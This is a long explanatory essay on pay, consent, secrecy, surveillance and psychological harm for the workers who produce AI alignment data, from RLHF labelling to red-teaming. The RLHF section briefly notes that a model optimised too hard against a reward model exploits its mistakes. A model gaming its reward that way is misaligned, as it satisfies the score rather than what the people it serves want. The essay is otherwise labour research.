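# Benefit sharing and consent for the people who supply AI alignment data

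## Who produces alignment training data and how it is used

Alignment training data consists of the human judgments and examples that AI companies use to make a trained model behave as they intend. People record which of two answers is better, write answers for the model to imitate, or try to provoke bad outputs so that the company can train against them. Tens of thousands of people do this for pay, usually through an outside firm. Others do it as research volunteers or as users of a chatbot.

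Benefit sharing and consent both concern what the companies owe these people. Benefit sharing means giving those who contributed to a product, or a wider group, part of the gains it brings. Informed consent is voluntary agreement by a competent person who understands what they are agreeing to. Both ideas developed in medical research, human genetics and the law on biological resources, and people disagree about how well they fit a labelling job. Part of that disagreement depends on what a person contributes and who ends up holding it.

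### From one person's judgment to a model's behaviour

A large language model is the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude. The developer, meaning the company that trains the model and earns from it, first teaches it to predict the next word across a huge body of text. A model at this stage tends to reproduce whatever patterns the text contained, including harmful ones (Coyne 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). The dominant remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

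InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 reworking of its GPT-3 model, is the standard early example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in detail. One of its sample prompts, the text a user types in, is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career."

A worker first writes a good answer to a prompt, called a demonstration. The developer then continues training the model on thousands of demonstrations so that its answers come to resemble the workers' answers. For prompts that InstructGPT's contractors wrote themselves, the median demonstration was only 18 tokens long, where a token is a word or part of one.

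The partly trained model then produces several answers to the career prompt, and a worker ranks them from best to worst. InstructGPT's workers ranked four to nine answers at a time. Ranking is a compact way to collect preference labels, each of which records the better of two outputs. Ranking four answers yields six labels, and ranking nine yields 36.

The developer uses the pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The difference between two answers' numbers stands for the odds that a person would prefer one to the other:

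probability that a worker prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50 per cent chance that the worker will choose each one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a three-point lead raises it to 95 per cent. For each pair, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the worker's actual choice, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large penalty and a large correction. After training on enough pairs, the model can score answers that no person has read.

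In the last step, the main model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the main model towards higher scores. InstructGPT's developers used about 31,000 customer prompts for this step and no new human labels. They also subtracted a penalty from the score whenever the model strayed far from the version trained on demonstrations, because a model optimised too hard against a reward model ends up exploiting its mistakes. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, use the same human input but skip the reward model and train on the preference labels directly.

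Red-team data comes from workers who converse with the model and try to make it produce something it should not, such as abuse or dangerous advice. The developer can use the records to measure how often the model fails, or have workers label them and add them to the training set. Ouyang and colleagues mentioned this second use only as an idea for later work, but it is now routine. As a result, some workers spend their time reading and writing material that the finished product is supposed to withhold.

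### InstructGPT's forty contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the project through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data firm Scale AI. The demonstration set held about 13,000 training prompts. More than 11,000 of these came from the contractors, though they wrote fewer separate instructions because the team built several training examples from a single one. The ranking set held about 33,000 prompts, each with six to 36 pairs to compare, for a total of roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons.

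The two rounds of extra training that produced InstructGPT took less than 2 per cent of the computation needed to train GPT-3, but they had a large effect. Labellers preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time.

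The people who preferred InstructGPT had also supplied its training data, so their preference could be circular. OpenAI checked this by hiring a second group who had produced none of the data, and they favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. Both groups came from the same vendors, so the result shows that the labels improved the model for people much like the labellers. It doesn't measure what fraction of the product's value the 40 contractors created. Their labels had an effect only because GPT-3 already existed, and customers had written four-fifths of the prompts in the ranking set.

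The researchers also shaped the labellers' judgments. Candidates had to pass a screening test that compared their labels with the researchers', with a cut-off at roughly 75 per cent agreement. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. They told labellers to put helpfulness first when making training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

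The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. Because of cost, most comparisons were labelled by just one contractor, so on many prompts one person's view decided the label, within rules that someone else had written.

### Human data in 2026

The workforce has grown since InstructGPT. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports on a risk assessment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to the article, roughly 50,000 people had access to the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, more than a thousand times InstructGPT's headcount. They generated around 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each. This volume isn't directly comparable with InstructGPT's, because an exchange is not the same unit as a preference label and some of the traffic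 was testing.

In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document that accompanied those models, Anthropic lists three jobs for which it engages workers through data work platforms: preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. All three would have been familiar in 2022, but training now involves much more besides them. Anthropic says its later training aims at the values in a written "constitution", and it trains partly on synthetic data, which other models generate.

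Models also make many of the judgments in place of people, which is usually called AI feedback. These models have often learned from human judgments themselves. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in unusual detail. Human annotators first verified a small set of preference pairs under a protocol that required them to use a search engine for factual claims and forbade them to leave the decision to a language model. Language models then labelled more pairs, using the most similar human-verified examples in their instructions as a guide. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

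A second stage extended the process to tens of millions more examples with no human involvement, and the team ultimately trained on 26 million. When they tested which parts of the procedure mattered, human annotation was one of them. A small amount of human work therefore still influences the whole dataset, but any one person's contribution is far harder to trace.

Some tasks don't require anyone to express a preference. A program can check whether the answer to a maths problem matches the known solution, or whether a piece of code passes its tests, and the developer can use the result as the reward. Liu and colleagues describe growing interest in this approach, but note that simple rules often cannot capture what people want from an answer. For example, no unit test can check whether career advice is tactful.

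When answers are checked automatically, people do their work earlier. Someone must still write the problem, the reference answer and the tests, and in medicine or law that takes a specialist. Developers therefore hire experts to write tasks and the grading rules, often called rubrics, that a program or another model uses to mark the results. These experts may never rank an output. Their contribution is also harder to measure in hours, because one good rubric can be used to mark any number of answers.

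### Three kinds of supplier

Most of the debate concerns data workers, the people paid to produce or check training data, whatever their legal employment status. They range from generalists who take whatever task appears on a platform to the specialists just described. Because they sold what they supplied, the argument is over whether the pay and terms were fair.

Other people supply data without selling it. Some take part in academic studies or volunteer contributions to open datasets, and many are customers. OpenAI took most of InstructGPT's ranking prompts from users of its Playground, a web page for trying out models, and told them through a recurring notice that it might train on what they typed. For the models it released that autumn, Anthropic (2026) lists user data from feedback and bug reports, along with data that users have explicitly permitted it to use. These suppliers get no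 wage, only a notice or a permission setting and whatever they gain from the product or the study.

Communities are the third kind, and the least like a party to a contract. A developer sometimes wants to know how a group speaks or what it finds offensive, and asks some of its members. Coyne observes that people can be useful here just by belonging to a representative pool, without special expertise. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European market covering all the training data of its Claude Opus 5 model, names Basque and Breton among the smaller languages that the company deliberately includes. A Breton speaker who rates answers in Breton may be a well-paid data worker, but the rating is valuable because of a language the speaker shares with many others who signed no contract.

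### The chain from developer to worker

Few data workers deal with the developer directly. Most work through one or more vendors, which are companies or platforms that recruit workers and sell their output. *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer by the campaigning organisation Privacy International, says that OpenAI bought data services from Scale AI, which recruited workers through a subsidiary called Remotasks. Kenyan workers told The Verge in 2023 that they had not known Remotasks belonged to Scale AI. Some didn't know what their labels were for, because the projects had code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst".

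Privacy International is arguing a case, and several of its examples concern images for self-driving cars, which are not alignment data. Still, its account contrasts with InstructGPT, whose contractors could ask the researchers questions in a chat room and are thanked by name in the published paper. Scale AI was one of the suppliers there too, so using a vendor does not by itself keep workers uninformed unless someone chooses to do so.

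Workers normally give up their rights to the labels and demonstrations they produce in return for a fee. The vendor passes the work and the rights to the developer, often after taking a percentage that it does not disclose to the worker. The developer ends up with the dataset, the reward model and the product. The exact terms are hard to check because most of the contracts are private. Anthropic, for instance, says that it works only with platforms committed to fair pay and safe workplaces, and that its procurement contracts with them set out the standards. A worker who thought a platform had broken one of these contracts would not ordinarily be a party to it and might never have seen it.

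Other developers can also reuse preference labels, so a label can help train a model for a company that had no dealings with the person who made it. Liu and colleagues built their collection from more than 40 public sources, including pairs that people had labelled for earlier projects, wherever the licences chosen by the datasets' publishers allowed it.

Public disclosures contain little information about the workers. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 has separate entries for licensed content, web pages, user data and synthetic data. It mentions "preference data used during reinforcement learning" but not the people who supplied it. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that surveys what developers disclose, does list human annotation among the company's sources in its *Anthropic Transparency Report*.

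### A share of value and a share of control

Two separate demands arise from this. One is for a share of the value the labels help create. Each label contributes little, and the worker has usually been paid for it. But together the labels helped turn a text predictor into a product people will pay for, and the developer can keep using them, or the reward model it trained on them, long after paying the workers. Researchers, customers and the owners of the computers also contributed to that product. The technical facts alone therefore don't settle whether a single payment to the workers is enough.

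The other demand is for a share of control, and here the suppliers' interests can differ. Coyne distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgments to new cases from annotators who have some authority over how a system should behave. Coyne argues that the second role requires a random or representative selection of the public, and probably also a developer that has agreed to let the group's decisions count. InstructGPT's contractors fit the first description much better, because OpenAI picked them partly for agreeing with its researchers. Ouyang and colleagues said they were not claiming that the researchers, the labellers or the customers were the right people to align a model to. A data worker might want a say because their work shaped the model, while a member of the public who has never labelled anything might want one because the model will affect them, so giving a say to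 one would not satisfy the other.

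## What is known about pay, job security and psychological harm

Nobody has counted the world's data workers. Because most contracts are private, the evidence on wages comes mainly from workers, through interviews with journalists and surveys that unions and workers' groups helped distribute. This evidence can show that a practice exists, but it is much less reliable for estimating how common the practice is.

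### Pay and unpaid time in the United States

The most detailed American figures are in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) released in September 2025 with partners including the advocacy group TechEquity. The union, part of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), organises people who work for Google's parent company and its contractors. Between April and July 2025, the union and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Their jobs ranged from rating search results to evaluating chatbot answers, so only some produced alignment data.

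The median wage was $15 an hour, based on 137 answers, and workers were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. Working those hours at that wage for 52 weeks would bring in $22,620, although more than half of the respondents had at least one other job. Part-time employees earned a median of $14.60 an hour, while full-time employees and independent contractors earned about $21. But contractors have no legal right to a minimum wage or overtime, and 56 per cent of them were not paid for time spent in training.

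Workers also wait at their computers for tasks to appear. Two-thirds waited at least three hours a week and a quarter more than eight, but only 30 per cent were paid for this time. Someone on the median wage and hours earns $435 a week. Three unpaid hours of waiting reduce the effective rate to $13.59 an hour, and eight reduce it to $11.76. Both rates are below the $13.75 minimum wage then in force in Missouri, where one Telus rater in the survey earned $14.

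Some projects also made pay depend on results. A former worker on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, described a red-teaming project that gave people two hours to make a model misbehave and paid them nothing if they failed. A failed attack can still be useful to a developer, since it suggests that the safeguards held.

Only 23 per cent of respondents had health insurance from their employer, and 25 per cent relied on public assistance, mostly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Vendors had suspended 31 per cent of them at some point, nearly always without pay. One Outlier worker lost three months of work to a suspension that a manager later reversed, and never learned the reason.

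Many respondents still wanted to keep these jobs if pay and conditions improved. They valued working from home at hours they chose. A third reported a disability, and the interviewees included a worker with long Covid who could no longer risk working on site and a mother who worked while her daughter napped. The hourly wage doesn't include the value of this flexibility. But some of the people who need it most have few other job options, which weakens their bargaining position.

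The organisers tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and passed it through worker networks. They couldn't draw a random sample because no list of all the workers exists. The invitation, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, said that the results would support organisations building worker power. People with grievances probably had more reason to answer, but workers who feared retaliation may have stayed away. A sample like this can't establish the organisers' conclusion that poor conditions are "widespread" in US data work.

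The pay figure has some outside support. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a guide on a recruitment company's blog, also puts entry-level annotation at $15 an hour, and a recruiter has no obvious reason to understate the pay.

### Kenya since 2023

The best-known case involves Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with a large operation in Nairobi. In 2023 TIME magazine reported that Sama had paid Kenyan workers as little as $1.32 an hour after tax to review and label tens of thousands of passages of text for OpenAI. The passages included detailed descriptions of murder, rape and child sexual abuse, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. OpenAI wanted the labels so that ChatGPT could detect such language and filter it from its answers, so the labels are alignment training data.

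Sama has long argued that work like this helps poor countries more than charity does. An earlier TIME article, excerpted by the Social Science Research Council, reports that the company claims to have lifted more than 50,000 people out of poverty and that its executives use the slogan "give work, not aid". The claim could be true even at $1.32 an hour, because that may still be more than a worker could earn elsewhere.

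More recent figures suggest that Kenyan pay has not changed much. In December 2025, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) asked 134 data workers in Kenya ten questions for *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*. The most common pay band was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540. That is $1.15 to $1.73 an hour for a 40-hour week, and about half of the respondents worked 40 to 60 hours. Most respondents labelled data, half did some content moderation, and 33 checked user preferences, the task closest to preference labelling. Sixty saw graphic content every day, but the researchers found no sign that those with more exposure earned more. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, a report from Nairobi for the news site 404 Media, Koebler (2026) gives an even lower figure of "just a few dollars a day" for many labellers.

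The national average may be the wrong comparison, since it includes people in jobs that these workers could not get. Wilson and colleagues cite an unemployment rate of 67 per cent among Kenyans aged 15 to 34. For someone who would otherwise be unemployed, $250 a month is a large improvement. The researchers accept that data work brings income to places with few formal jobs, but point out that this shortage also lets firms offer low wages and insecure contracts.

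The work can also stop without warning. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026), former moderators describe months "on the bench", when an outsourcing firm stopped their pay but expected them to remain on call. They also say automated scores affected their bonuses and contract renewals. AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning research group, gathered these accounts partly through private messaging groups and gives no sample size, so they are best read as individual testimony.

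Mass dismissals are better documented. Stockwell (2024) reports in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* that Sama's Nairobi hub laid off all 260 of its content moderators in 2023. Heyworth, in *Wellbeing in Crisis*, cites an April 2026 Guardian story about a Kenyan firm that sacked more than 1,000 workers after losing a contract with Meta. When one client provides most of a vendor's work, the vendor can keep a promise of stable employment only while that client keeps the contract.

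Less is known about India. Wilson and colleagues refer to interviews in which annotators there and in Madagascar described pervasive surveillance and rising productivity demands. Without comparable pay figures for India, we can't assume that wages there match those in Kenya.

Secrecy about clients makes pay, job security and psychological harm harder to study. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, worked with members of the African Content Moderators Union to reconstruct who supplies whom. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New report alleges that big tech companies tend to be secretive* summarises research by that union and the nonprofit PersonalData.io. The research traced data from 39 African countries to subcontractors based mostly in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, and from there to clients including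 Meta, OpenAI and Samsung. In Wilson and colleagues' survey, 51 of the 134 workers said they had worked directly for OpenAI. That is surprising because the industry relies on vendors, and some of these workers may have named the client rather than the vendor that hired them.

Independent ratings could make up for some of this secrecy. Fairwork, a research project at the Oxford Internet Institute, scores companies on five principles: fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. It published a rating of Sama in 2023. *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025), which Fairwork wrote after the death of a Nigerian TikTok worker in Kenya, describes the project's method as using evidence to bring companies into discussions and push them to improve. But workers can't learn from a company-wide score what a particular client's project will pay.

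AWU-CWA and TechEquity say that no major technology company has put the standards of Fairwork and similar bodies into practice. Anthropic's stated standards for its platforms seem to contradict this, but outsiders can't check without seeing the wages actually paid.

### Medical evidence from content moderators

The strongest data on psychological harm come from a related job, content moderation. Moderators review social media posts and remove those that break the rules, often for the same outsourcing firms that label data for AI. In December 2024 lawyers for 185 former Facebook moderators in Kenya filed medical reports with a Nairobi court. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had assessed the 144 claimants who volunteered. Kanyanya classed 81 per cent of them as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), Stockwell reports.

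Even if none of the other 41 claimants had severe PTSD, the rate for the whole group would be about 63 per cent. A clinician's assessment is also stronger evidence than a questionnaire. But people who join a lawsuit against a former employer are likely to be worse affected than colleagues who don't, so the figure can't be applied to moderators in general. Meta declined to comment on the reports because of the litigation. It said its contracts with outside firms set expectations about counselling, training and fair pay, and that moderators can blur graphic images or view them in black and white.

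*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) largely avoided this selection problem by surveying 160 of about 200 moderators at one international company. It used the CORE-10, a ten-question measure of distress over the past week, with each question scored from 0 to 4. About 24 per cent of the moderators had moderate to severe distress, and 34 per cent scored at a level associated with clinical depression. Those who saw distressing material daily scored about 4.5 points higher than those who saw it less often.

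An earlier anonymous online survey found moderate to severe distress in 34.6 per cent of respondents. Spence and DeMarco suggest that traumatised people may have been more willing to answer such surveys. In their own study, the employer passed on the questionnaire, so staff may have been guarded in their answers. The company may also be a relatively mild case. Only 29 per cent of its moderators saw distressing material every day, and half of those who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

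Results from Africa are much worse. Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Exposure*, surveyed 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries and interviewed 15 of them. Of those surveyed, 55 per cent scored in the two most severe bands of the CORE-10. Spence and DeMarco's 24 per cent also includes people with moderate distress, whom the African figure excludes, so the gap is wider than the two percentages indicate. The mean score was 21.9 in the African sample and 10.7 in Spence and DeMarco's.

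Several things could explain the difference. The African researchers recruited through moderators' online groups, and 62 per cent of their respondents had left the job. Two-thirds reported seeing distressing content several times a day. But the current TikTok moderators alone averaged 17.2, so including former workers doesn't explain the whole difference.

Working conditions seem to matter as well as content. Interviewees said their employers had let their work permits expire, which left them afraid of the police and unable to visit home. They also said that counsellors told managers what they had heard in confidence. Former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower on the distress scale than those without a job.

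Former TikTok moderators were also more distressed than current ones, which Abdelkadir and colleagues interpret as evidence of lasting damage. They may be right, but a single survey can't rule out that the most distressed people were the first to leave. The Kenyan and African studies also aren't fully independent, because members of the moderators' union helped write several of them and the same workers may have answered more than one survey.

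Rates like those at Spence and DeMarco's company are not unusual among people whose work exposes them to others' trauma. *A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material* cites PTSD in 13 per cent of Canadian lawyers over eight months, and high levels of secondary traumatic stress in 25 per cent of the members of a US task force on internet crimes against children. The measures differ, so the comparison is rough.

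### How far moderation resembles alignment work

The alignment data workers who most resemble content moderators are those who label toxic text, as Sama's workers did for OpenAI, and those who produce red-team data. They also read disturbing material in bulk, usually under a duty of confidentiality, though they see more text and less video of real events. Someone who ranks answers about career advice has little in common with a moderator.

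Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red-teamers help to create harmful material, whereas content moderators view it. This difference could make red-teaming more harmful to workers than moderation. To test whether a model will write racist propaganda, for example, a worker may have to adopt the voice and coded language of a white supremacist, record what the model produces, and start again. In interviews and press accounts, red-teamers have described guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance.

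Pendse and colleagues support their argument with research on soldiers who killed in war and on slaughterhouse workers, whose experiences are very different from typing prompts. Their most relevant evidence is an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner they knew was not real. Participants still showed physical signs of stress, though the effect was weaker when the learner communicated only through text.

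Red-teamers in a study by Anthropic, however, felt positively about their tasks. None of this work establishes what share of red-teamers suffer lasting harm. The paper's figure of 93.1 per cent for moderate to severe distress among moderators may also be unreliable, because it appears to refer to the same earlier survey for which Spence and DeMarco give 34.6 per cent.

Developers recognise the risk of psychological harm. In its account of its external red-teaming, OpenAI recommends mental health resources, fair compensation and informed consent. Many workers lower down the supply chain get no mental health support. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 62 per cent said their employer offered none, and 1 per cent had a cap on the time they spent with sensitive content. Seventy per cent said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for such content, and 11 per cent said they would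 lose their job if they refused.

The moderation studies' findings on graphic content apply to red-teaming and safety labelling, but hardly at all to ordinary ranking. Their findings on insecurity apply more widely, because a worker who ranks harmless answers can still face unpaid waiting or a suspension without explanation. Krista Pawloski, a worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform, told the US researchers that people left their computers on overnight and started work at 3 am when good jobs appeared.

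### The market for experts

Specialists can earn far more than the workers described so far. AITraining.jobs gathers listings from vendors' job boards. Its *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* showed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, more than three times the median in the US survey. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same site, gives typical rates for US residents in law, medicine and finance, from $24 at the lowest-paying platform to $300 at the highest. Only 18 per cent of the site's listings were open worldwide, so pay depends on location as well as expertise.

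Workers can't tell from an advertised rate how many hours they will be offered. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) describes a writer, Katya, who had lost marketing work to automation. The vendor Mercor took her on to write sample questions, ideal answers and the criteria for judging them. She enjoyed the work and thought the pay was good. Two days after she started, the project paused, and within days it was cancelled. She never learned who the client was. When Mercor next offered her work, on a Sunday evening, the induction began 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep.

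High pay can compensate for some of this. Someone who found 29 hours a week at $50 an hour would earn the US survey's annual figure of $22,620 in about 16 weeks. Whether that is enough depends on the person's other income. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the expert workforce includes people with full-time jobs who train models in the evenings, as well as laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates. When a project is cancelled, those with full-time jobs lose some extra money, but Katya was saving for the deposit on a flat.

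Qualifications don't guarantee expert rates. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the vendor recruited biology specialists and then gave them much the same tasks as everyone else.

### Wages beside vendor valuations

According to 科技迷M, Mercor reached a valuation of $10 billion in 2025 and says that about 30,000 experts work through it each week. This comes to roughly $333,000 of company value per expert. Lu, citing TIME, says that each major AI lab spends about $1 billion a year on human training data.

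Valuations like these are estimates of what future profits will be worth, and they can fall as quickly as they rose. Mercor, for example, does not have $333,000 in cash per expert to distribute. Critics often compare valuations with wages. Koebler, for instance, writes that labellers have not benefited from the "runaway valuations" of AI companies. But a vendor may also be worth a lot because it built good recruitment software or because its investors took a risk that paid off, and a vendor that makes no profit can still pay people too little to live on.

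Employing 1,000 Kenyan workers at $250 a month costs $3 million a year in wages. Doubling their pay would cost another $3 million, or 0.3 per cent of a $1 billion data budget. A developer with that budget could hardly claim that it couldn't afford to pay more, though it might still deny that it owed the workers more.

A better test of the bargain would compare what the client pays for an hour of work with what the worker receives, after allowing for the vendor's costs. The difference would show how much of the client's money the vendor keeps, though a large difference alone would not settle whether the bargain is fair. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want vendors to tell workers both the wage and the price they charge the client.

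## What informed consent requires of a labelling contract

Data workers usually accept their terms by clicking a button on a platform or signing a contract with an outsourcing firm. Vendors cite this agreement when critics complain, but it is only one part of informed consent. Medical ethicists usually divide valid consent into five elements. The person asking must share the facts that matter to the decision (disclosure). The person deciding must grasp those facts (understanding), be capable of making such a decision (competence) and be free from controlling pressure (voluntariness). They must also give permission, rather than just go along with what happens (authorisation).

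Courts often enforce contract terms that a person never read, as long as they had a fair chance to read them. A labelling contract can therefore be binding even when the worker's consent would not meet the standard required for medical treatment.

### What the contracts tell workers

*Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on these mostly private contracts. The researchers helped five moderators in Kenya and Nigeria demand their files from Sama and the French outsourcing company Teleperformance under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. They argue that the law applies because both companies have European offices. Five months of requests produced a contract or appointment letter for four of the workers and secrecy agreements for two.

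The hiring documents disclosed very little about the work. Teleperformance hired one person as a Swahili customer service representative and said the job would only involve translation, but the worker ended up moderating content. Sama gave another worker a description of duties that referred to helping "our community" and to "reports of potentially abusive content", but never mentioned content moderation or warned that the material could be traumatic. Teleperformance's terms also let managers change a worker's duties at their discretion, so even an accurate description could have become outdated.

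Four workers at two firms can't represent an industry, and all four were moderators or call-centre staff rather than labellers. Several also co-wrote the paper as members of the moderators' union. But the companies supplied the documents, so the evidence of vague wording doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

Wider surveys suggest that the problem is common. Fairwork's *Cloudwork Report 2025* (2025) found that six online work platforms had contracts consistent with how people actually worked on them. Allwork.Space's *Report finds widespread worker exploitation in online gig economy* (2025) gives the total number of platforms as 16 and says that more than half used vague terms that shifted risk onto workers. Some of these platforms, such as Fiverr, mainly sell freelance work other than data labelling. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, describes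 many data workers in Asia and Africa who have no written terms.

Code names like those on Remotasks also appear in job listings. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes one project, "Spoofy Doo", that paid people in Egypt $50 to record videos that looked like security camera footage, without telling them who wanted the videos. The Dutch nonprofit SOMO tried to identify the clients of data work companies from public sources. Its 2026 study, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (Silva), links at least 30 of these companies to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon, Google and Meta had refused the year before to disclose which annotation services they used. Workers have little chance of finding out who their tasks are for if researchers need months to trace the clients.

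SOMO's study mostly maps suppliers and doesn't go through contracts clause by clause, but it does mention one important term. In 2024, Intercept Brasil reported that a platform used by Google made workers waive their right to collective legal action. A worker who has lost $50 in unpaid tasks is unlikely to sue alone, so the waiver may leave workers with small claims no realistic remedy.

Most data workers are adults who can judge a job offer, so their competence to consent is rarely in doubt. The exceptions are cases where the person in the data is not the person who signs. Dias found a 2024 project that paid workers in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico between $2 and $20 for ten videos of a child. A three-year-old in such a video is too young to consent to its sale, even if the worker agrees to it.

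### Secrecy clauses

The two secrecy agreements that Tighanimine and colleagues obtained from Sama define confidential information to include employee information and anything related to the company's operations. A worker who told a union organiser about shift lengths or performance targets could be in breach. The duty lasts five years after the job ends, and the company can seek damages as well as ask a court to stop the worker from speaking. Sama didn't give the workers a copy when it hired them, so they couldn't look up the 17 clauses they had to follow.

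Some confidentiality terms are reasonable. A red-teamer who published a reliable way to get weapons instructions out of a model would put other people at risk, and a developer may want to hide an unreleased product from competitors. Neither reason justifies keeping a worker's hours, pay or exposure to graphic content secret. Secrecy about these also makes the next recruit's consent less informed, because former workers can't tell them what a code-named project involves.

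Clients encourage this secrecy. Silva found that Amazon's cloud marketplace checks whether a labelling vendor's employees sign non-disclosure agreements, but found no sign that it checks their working conditions. Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention*, want the International Labour Organization's rules on platform work to limit agreements that stop workers from organising or discussing their work. Developers could still protect their attack methods and product plans under such a limit.

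### Four permissions in one signature

A labelling contract usually combines permission to assign the worker tasks, show them disturbing material, monitor them, and later use the data for other purposes. A worker might agree to the tasks and refuse the rest, so a single signature is weak evidence of which permissions they accepted.

An accurate description of the work and the pay is probably enough for informed consent to the task itself. Recruiters don't always provide one. The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* reports that critics accuse Scale AI of "bait-and-switch" recruitment, in which the advertised job is better than the actual one.

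Informed consent requires more when the material is disturbing. A phrase like "sensitive content" could mean swearing or descriptions of child abuse, and people may misjudge how the material will affect them until they have seen some of it. In Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024), students describe a worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide. They recommend warning workers about the content and letting them move to less toxic projects. The option to move helps only if the other projects pay about as much, and the students learned that toxic work may be the best-paid work available to some annotators.

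### Monitoring and the complaints against Scale AI

On 27 October 2026 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over its Outlier platform, two with the Austrian regulator and one each with the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (noyb, 2026) puts Outlier's workforce at more than 900,000 freelancers. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) describes three grievances: trackers on workers' devices, repeated face scans to verify identity, and requests for personal data that Scale allegedly never answered. The trackers allegedly sent details about workers to companies including TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook. The French complaint alleges that one tracker logged cursor movements and typing.

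Scale told Reuters that the allegations in noyb's privacy complaints were "unfounded and inaccurate", and that it discloses its practices and requires consent for them (EconoTimes, *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform*, 2026). No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

Scale relies on consent much less in its legal documents than in its public statement. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), since replaced by a March 2026 version, lists the company's legal ground for each use of workers' data. The grounds are contractual necessity, legal obligation and its own "legitimate interest", not consent. In an August 2026 notice about screen monitoring, Scale says it doesn't rely on consent under the GDPR, according to Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026).

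This may be lawful. The GDPR lets a company process data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that the person's rights don't outweigh, and Scale has a real need to detect fraud. Dias found Brazilian workers using ChatGPT to classify posts, which defeats the purpose of paying for human judgment. But other EU rules generally require consent for trackers that a website doesn't need to function, and it is hard to see why a labelling platform would need one from LinkedIn. Face data used to identify someone also needs an extra justification under the GDPR, and legitimate interest is not one the law accepts. Scale's position looks weakest on trackers and face data, although it may have legal arguments it hasn't made public.

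On monitored projects, Scale captures a worker's screen about once a minute. The images can include private messages and other browser tabs, and Scale deletes most of them after seven days. Workers start the capture tool themselves and can refuse to, but those who refuse can't do paid sessions on projects that require it. Popular AI reports that they can still take unmonitored work. How freely they can refuse depends on how much unmonitored work is available, which they can't judge without figures from Scale.

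Legal scholars have long doubted that individual consent protects workers against their employers. *Worker Data Rights*, published by the German political foundation FES, argues that workers also need collective rights to oversee how companies use their data. A works council could question a tracker that no individual worker would challenge for fear of losing a project.

### Indian tailors with cameras on their heads

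Later uses of the data are the hardest to consent to, because the worker may never learn about them. Yadav (2026) reports in *Indian Workers Are Resisting Efforts to Train Their AI Robot Replacements* that a garment factory outside Delhi made each tailor wear a tiny camera on the head. Human resources staff said the footage would show clients the quality of the work, which would bring in more orders and lead to pay rises. The tailors suspected the real purpose was to train AI. Some prised the cameras open, put the memory cards in their phones and found three-minute clips of their hands, their work and everything they had said.

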